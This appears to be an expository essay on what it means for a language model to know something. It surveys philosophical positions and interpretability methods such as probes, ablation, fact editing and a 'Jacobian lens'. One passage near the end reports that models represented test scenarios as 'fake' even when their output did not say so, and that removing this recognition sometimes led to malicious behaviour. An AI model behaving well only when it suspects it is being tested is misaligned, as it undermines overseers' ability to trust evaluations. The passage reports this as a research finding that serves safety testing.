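Critics have proposed several candidates for the separate states. One is the pattern of activations that each sentence produces. Ramsey and colleagues object that this pattern vanishes when the network processes another sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. Another candidate is the network's lasting tendency to produce that pattern. But all these tendencies come from the same weights, so we can't say that one contributed to an answer while another did not. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code with a separate state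 for each proposition would seriously undermine the argument, but in 1990 they saw no reason to expect one.

Later findings about features and edits are relevant to the second premise. Researchers can suppress a feature and see whether a particular answer depended on it, which is close to the detective's question. But features are patterns of activation, so the objection about duration applies to them too. Many also represent only a concept, such as a bridge, and not a claim about it.

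Edits that change one fact in the weights are more direct evidence, because they resemble Henry's forgetting. However, Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a well-known edit, which made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, worked in only one direction. When given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, models seem to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. The separate pieces of information a network stores might therefore not correspond to what we would ordinarily call separate beliefs.

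Neither kind of evidence bears on the first premise, which many philosophers reject. William Lycan, for example, expects beliefs to turn out to be information-bearing states with only a few of the properties we usually attribute to them. Ramsey and colleagues answer that by such a generous standard we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. The warning is fair, but no one has a general rule for when a theory has changed so much that its old terms no longer refer to anything, and Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding this is a matter of judgement.

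### Behaviour or mechanism

Daniel Dennett rejects the first premise. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he proposes that we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For instance, we can predict that a chess program will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. If such predictions work reliably and in detail, on Dennett's view the system has the beliefs we attributed to it, however it stores them.

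Chalmers says that purely behavioural approaches have gradually fallen out of favour. He prefers the project David Lewis described in 1974, of working out what a person believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about that person. For an AI system, the starting point would be its weights, activations, training history and relevant surroundings.

The aim is *thought logging*, Chalmers's term for keeping a running record of a system's attitudes to propositions. A chess program's log might show that the program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

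A log of a system's attitudes has to record propositions, not just active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. It also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system might represent a war as something that has happened, something that is likely, or something it is trying to bring about. The log has to be limited to active or important attitudes, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end.

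Chalmers determines what an internal state represents by looking at what it carries information about and how the system uses it. Philosophers widely expect neither test to be enough alone. The information test works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use test often leaves several interpretations open.

Chalmers avoids the dispute over machine minds by relying only on "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In that sense, a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. Searle could accept this without changing his position, since he allows loose talk of thermostats having beliefs and objects only to the claim that they literally have them. Chalmers thinks disputes about what really counts as belief are at least partly verbal.

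Whether we judge knowledge by behaviour or by mechanism matters when a system holds information that it doesn't show. Language models can sometimes pick a fact from a list of options but not recall it when asked directly. If we went by behaviour alone, we would have to say that such a model partly knows the fact. Chalmers similarly borrows Eric Schwitzgebel's term "in-between believing" for unstable cases. A record of the mechanism could show whether the fact is missing or is present but doesn't reach the answer.

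### A price, a load of food and a language model

These positions give different answers for a market price, a group of ants carrying a load, and a language model.

| What knowing requires | Price | Ants | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the kind brains produce | No | No | Not just by running a program |
| Statements that a community checks and uses | Arguably, in a prediction market | No | Only as part of a community |
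| A separate state for each belief | In some markets | No | Undecided |
| Generalised attitudes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour that beliefs help to predict | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |

Searle ties understanding to the biology of brains, though he allows that other materials might have the same causal powers. On his view, traders understand things, but a market price presumably doesn't. His argument applies to a language model as much as to the Yale programs he discussed, because a person could in principle carry out the model's calculations by hand.

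Bird's conditions suit a prediction market fairly well. Each price amounts to a statement about probability, traders can profit by correcting it, and other people act on it. The ants produce nothing that could be true or false. A language model produces statements, but Bird's account is about communities, so the model would count as an instrument that a community uses, like a journal or a laboratory.

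Ramsey and colleagues' standard requires that a system be able to lose one belief while keeping others. A market in contingent claims meets it surprisingly well, because each possible state has its own price. The ants as a group don't meet it, because their load has only one direction at a time. Whether language models meet it depends on how separately they store what they have learned.

All three qualify under Chalmers's generous standard, because each has a state that carries information and guides what happens next. The standard is therefore a useful starting point for interpretation, but a poor way to tell thermostats from minds.

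Dennett's approach asks whether attributing beliefs to a system predicts more than a simpler description would. For the ants it mostly doesn't. If the group believed that the way out was on the left, we would expect the ants to still head left after putting the load down and picking it up again, but their shared memory of direction disappears when they stop pulling. A short rule about when each ant leads and follows predicts them better. We have no such short rule for a language model, and attributing beliefs to it often works. But it would also lead us to expect a model that can recall a fact in one direction, from A to B, to recall it from B to A, which models often can't.

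## How to find out what a trained model knows

Asking a language model questions can reveal some of what it knows, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing. The model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other, or recognise an answer it can't produce. Researchers therefore also look inside the model to test whether the information is present in its activations, whether the model uses it, where the weights store it, and whether another method can elicit it. A positive result on one test doesn't guarantee a positive result on the others.

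### Reading information with a probe

To test whether information is present in a model, researchers usually train a probe. Suppose we want to know whether a model represents the difference between nouns and other words. We run it on text in which the nouns are already labeled, record the activations in one layer, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict "noun" or "not a noun" from them. Then we test the probe on new text. Most probes are linear, which means they take a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability.

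A linear probe can miss information completely. Suppose two neurons are each on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, and the probe must detect whether exactly one of them is on. A probe on either neuron alone does no better than chance. Neither does a linear probe trained on both, because any weight on the first neuron helps when the second is off and hurts equally when the second is on. Training leaves the weights at zero, and the probe gives a probability of 50% every time. A probe with a hidden layer, built like the toy network with two switches, gets every case right.

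(Counting right answers can hide this failure. The rule "at least one neuron is on" is linear and gets three of the four combinations right, so a linear probe could score 75% without detecting the fact we care about.)

Whether information is present therefore depends on what is reading it. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited powers, which would find the whole bit in the two neurons. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose counting only what a reader from some chosen family V can extract:

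I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that the best reader in the family leaves when given X, and H_V(Y) is the uncertainty that the best reader leaves without X. In the example, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The best linear reader still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when given both neurons, so the usable information is zero. A reader with a hidden layer leaves none, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit.

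*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. It gives the example of encrypted text, where decrypting a message tells a reader with unlimited computing power nothing new but increases the usable information for everyone else.

Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. In the toy network, units A and B can't contain any information that the two switches don't, but a linear reader can get the answer from A and B and not from the switches. If a linear probe fails at one layer of a language model, the information may still be there in a form that a later layer makes easier to read.

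Stronger probes have the opposite problem, because they can work out things the model never does. The first layer's activations contain the words of the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could work out almost anything that follows from the prompt. Even a modest probe can learn the answers itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns that "walk" is a verb and can then label it correctly by recognising the word, whether or not the activations represent its role in the sentence.

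In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model or from the probe's own training. In a control task, we give each word a random label, such as "noun" for "walk" and "adverb" for "river", and use the same label wherever the word appears. We then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of only 2 points, so we can't tell whether its accuracy came from the model or the probe. A score of 96% with 70% on the control would be much better evidence that the model represents the information. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more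 selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe for the control task simply memorises each word's label. Low selectivity may therefore reflect how well a probe memorises, and doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

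A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

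### Switching parts off and swapping them

Even a highly selective probe may detect information that the rest of the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, we have to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

In an ablation, we replace a component's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on unrelated text. If the model then gets worse at a task, it depended on something from that component. But we may not learn what, because zeros can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that alone may make it fail.

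A more specific test is to insert activations from a chosen input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". We then run it again, replacing one component's activations with those from "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes to "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the rest of the model uses it. Simply damaging the component would be unlikely to produce "Rome" in particular.

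Ablations can also have surprisingly small effects. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its own output raised the score of the word the model was about to produce. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output from other prompts and measured how far the score fell once later layers had responded. In most layers, the score fell by less than the layer's own contribution. We would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose an input.

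When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and some later layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair. Some training methods switch off components at random, which would train a network to work without them, but this model was not trained that way.

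Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varies greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model does better without the head, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to their results.

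Some self-repair happens without any component taking over. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head often makes that size smaller, so everything that remains gets scaled up. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales the rest up by 2%. The score then changes by

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21,

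although the head's contribution was 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. In such a case, the small effect is no evidence that another component holds the same information.

A small effect from removing a component can therefore mean that the component was idle, that another component took over, or that rescaling hid the loss. To tell these apart, researchers can measure the component's own contribution before removing it, record how later components respond, and remove likely substitutes at the same time. Without such checks, switching off synergistic heads or a neuron that detects French cannot distinguish between these explanations.

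Layers also counteract each other when nobody has disturbed the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. If the two contributions are equally large, the later layer removes about a fifth of the earlier one. The effect was absent from untrained models and grew during training.

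Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces candidate features, and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. If they are right, a probe trained on one layer might detect information that the next layer removes. The information would be present in the probed layer, but the model's answer might not depend on it.

### Locating and editing a fact

A model's weights store the facts it has learned. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for locating these facts, and ROME, a method for changing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where causal tracing locates it.

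In one tracing example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". When researchers add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then copy the original activations back into the noisy run, for one word and a few layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the copied activations carried information about the answer. Meng and colleagues found that the effect was largest, on average, in fairly early layers of neurons.

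ROME changes the weights of one such layer. Let *k* be the activations that represent the subject and *v* the output that would make the model give the new answer. In simplified form, ROME replaces the layer's table of weights W with

W′ = W + (*v* − W*k*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying W′ by *k* gives *v*, so the layer now produces the new output for this subject. The change doesn't affect inputs at right angles to *k*. (The full method also accounts for overlap between different subjects' activations.) As in a Hopfield network, the rule stores an association by adding the product of two patterns to the existing weights.

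On average, edits to layer 6 of GPT-J achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. This might suggest that layer 6 stores the facts.

Hase and colleagues tested this conclusion on 652 facts and found that the success of an edit at a given layer was almost unrelated to whether tracing located the fact there. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers people usually edit.

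The relationship is weak partly because edits scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But an edit that works at almost any layer is even less useful for finding where the original fact was stored. Tracing also follows information through the activations, which may be far from the weights that supplied it, so changing the output by intervening at one layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there.

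A related claim is that individual facts are stored in a handful of "knowledge neurons". Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that they could find two to five such neurons for a fact, and that switching them off made the right answer less likely while mostly not affecting other answers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", so the search finds grammatical patterns as readily as facts. Switching these neurons off shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model chose.

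Niu and colleagues also argue that researchers have set too low a standard for successful edits. They cite a test by Yao and colleagues in which an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Edits passed about 90% of tests that only rephrased the original statement, but about 50% of tests like this one. Niu and colleagues added two requirements. A model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, and a model that knows dentists treat toothache should know that they treat tooth pain. Edits made with ROME met neither requirement. Niu and colleagues conclude that the edited weights store patterns of word use, which don't amount to knowledge.

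The tests are a good check on edits, but they don't fully support this conclusion. Unedited models also have trouble reversing facts, possibly because training stores the two directions as separate entries. An edit that works in only one direction may have changed only one entry. This counts against the idea that a fact has a single location, but the changed entry could still be part of what the model knows.

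### Answers that a model never gives

A model may have information that doesn't reach its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by comparing how well different methods rank possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

K = the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

They then calculate K with scores from the model's visible behaviour and again with scores from a linear probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher K than any visible score does, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

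One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
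| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model usually answered "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When Gekhman and colleagues suggested "Volvo Buses" and asked whether it was correct, the model gave "true" a probability of 98%, but it did the same for "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

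The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with between 7 and 9 billion weights. The probe had a higher K than every visible score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best visible score's, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, both of these were true and the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

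The model showed more knowledge when asked to check an answer than when asked to produce one, so a better question can bring out some of the knowledge that looks hidden. The definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with every possible visible score, but the study tried only three. The gap between the probe and the visible scores might narrow with a better prompt or widen with a better probe.

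The probe also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on labelled answers to similar questions. They kept the test facts out of its training data and chose types of question whose answers are hard to guess, so it can't just have memorised the answers. It might still have learned what a plausible answer looks like, for example that companies with "Buses" in their name make buses. A control that keeps such clues but removes the facts would help rule this out.

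Gekhman and colleagues say a model knows an answer perfectly when K is 1, but K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave "Volvo" just an 8% chance of being correct, and ranked it correctly because the wrong answers scored even lower. With one correct answer and five wrong ones, a random ranking puts the correct answer first one time in six. Perfect ranking of a short list is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a particular fact, though luck is unlikely to explain the overall result, because many questions had far more candidates.

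The information was of limited practical use. The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they chose the most likely word at each step. Selecting the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%. Much of the gain therefore depends on supplying an answer that the model wouldn't produce.

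### Concepts that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic try to separate the information a model can report from everything else in its activations. They look for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in each activation would change the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts:

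J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the list of activations in the layer and *h*_final the list in the final layer. Multiplying J by the table that the model uses to turn final activations into word scores gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. The average matters because a direction might lead to a word in one particular prompt for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting tool the Jacobian lens. In the middle layers, about 25 of its directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

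The lens can reveal intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions like this, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

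In a further experiment, researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from reappearing in the lens directions. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

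Other tasks don't depend on the lens directions at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" during all three tasks, though only the first two depended on it.

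The contrast was even clearer for line length. When a model continued text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but a similar swap did not change where the model broke its lines. The model could use the line length without representing it in the form it needed to report it.

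This suggests that what a model can say about itself is a poor guide to everything it uses. The lens may also help people who test models for safety. In some tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model's output didn't mention that the scenario might be a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well.

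The lens covers only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, and swaps worked much less well for number words than for countries. It shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, which could be due to a flaw in the lens or to how the model works. Because the lens's directions are defined by their effects on words, we should expect them to affect verbal reports. The results on unspoken reasoning are more informative because the definition didn't guarantee them.

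### Two mistaken inferences

A model may know something that no single component represents, so people who examine its parts one at a time can easily underestimate what it knows. Llama 3 8B can work out 226 − 68 with neurons that each favour a whole set of answers. Someone who checked each neuron and found none for 158 would be wrong to conclude that the model can't do the subtraction. The lens could lead to the same mistake about the length of a line, because the model used a number that the lens didn't show.

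The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model knows something because a probe can read it. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the answers perfectly, but the model usually said "BMW". Its activations contained information about the right answer, but the answers it gave depended on something else. In the minimal sense of knowing, we should say only that the model contains the information, at least until we find a task in which its behaviour depends on it. Even that claim requires a control to show that the probe didn't supply the information itself.

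A claim that a model knows something is well supported when several kinds of evidence agree. The model should answer correctly across different phrasings and in tasks that apply the fact, and its answers should change when the fact does. This is enough for knowledge in the minimal sense. To claim that a particular representation carries the knowledge, we also need a selective probe that can read it on new examples, and a swap that changes the answers as predicted without changing unrelated ones. The spider experiment comes close to this, because the researchers read the concept and replaced it, and the model then gave the number of legs for the replacement.

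Evidence that a model doesn't know something is much weaker, because each failed test rules out only one way of finding the information. A model that gives the right answer once in every 2,000 attempts has a 61% chance of failing 1,000 attempts in a row. Running more linear probes won't help if the information is encoded as an exclusive-or, because no linear probe can detect it.

We can estimate how reliable our tests are by training models on facts that we choose, then checking how often the tests find them. Suppose the tests find 60% of the facts we planted and wrongly report 5% of those we didn't. If we start with a 50% chance that a model knows a fact, a positive result raises that probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. A negative result lowers it only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95), or 30%. These figures assume that planted facts are as easy to find as facts a model learned in ordinary training.

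The best evidence that a model doesn't know something often comes from outside the model. If someone tosses a coin after training has ended, and nothing in the prompt depends on the result, we can be confident without examining the model's neurons that it doesn't know how the coin landed.
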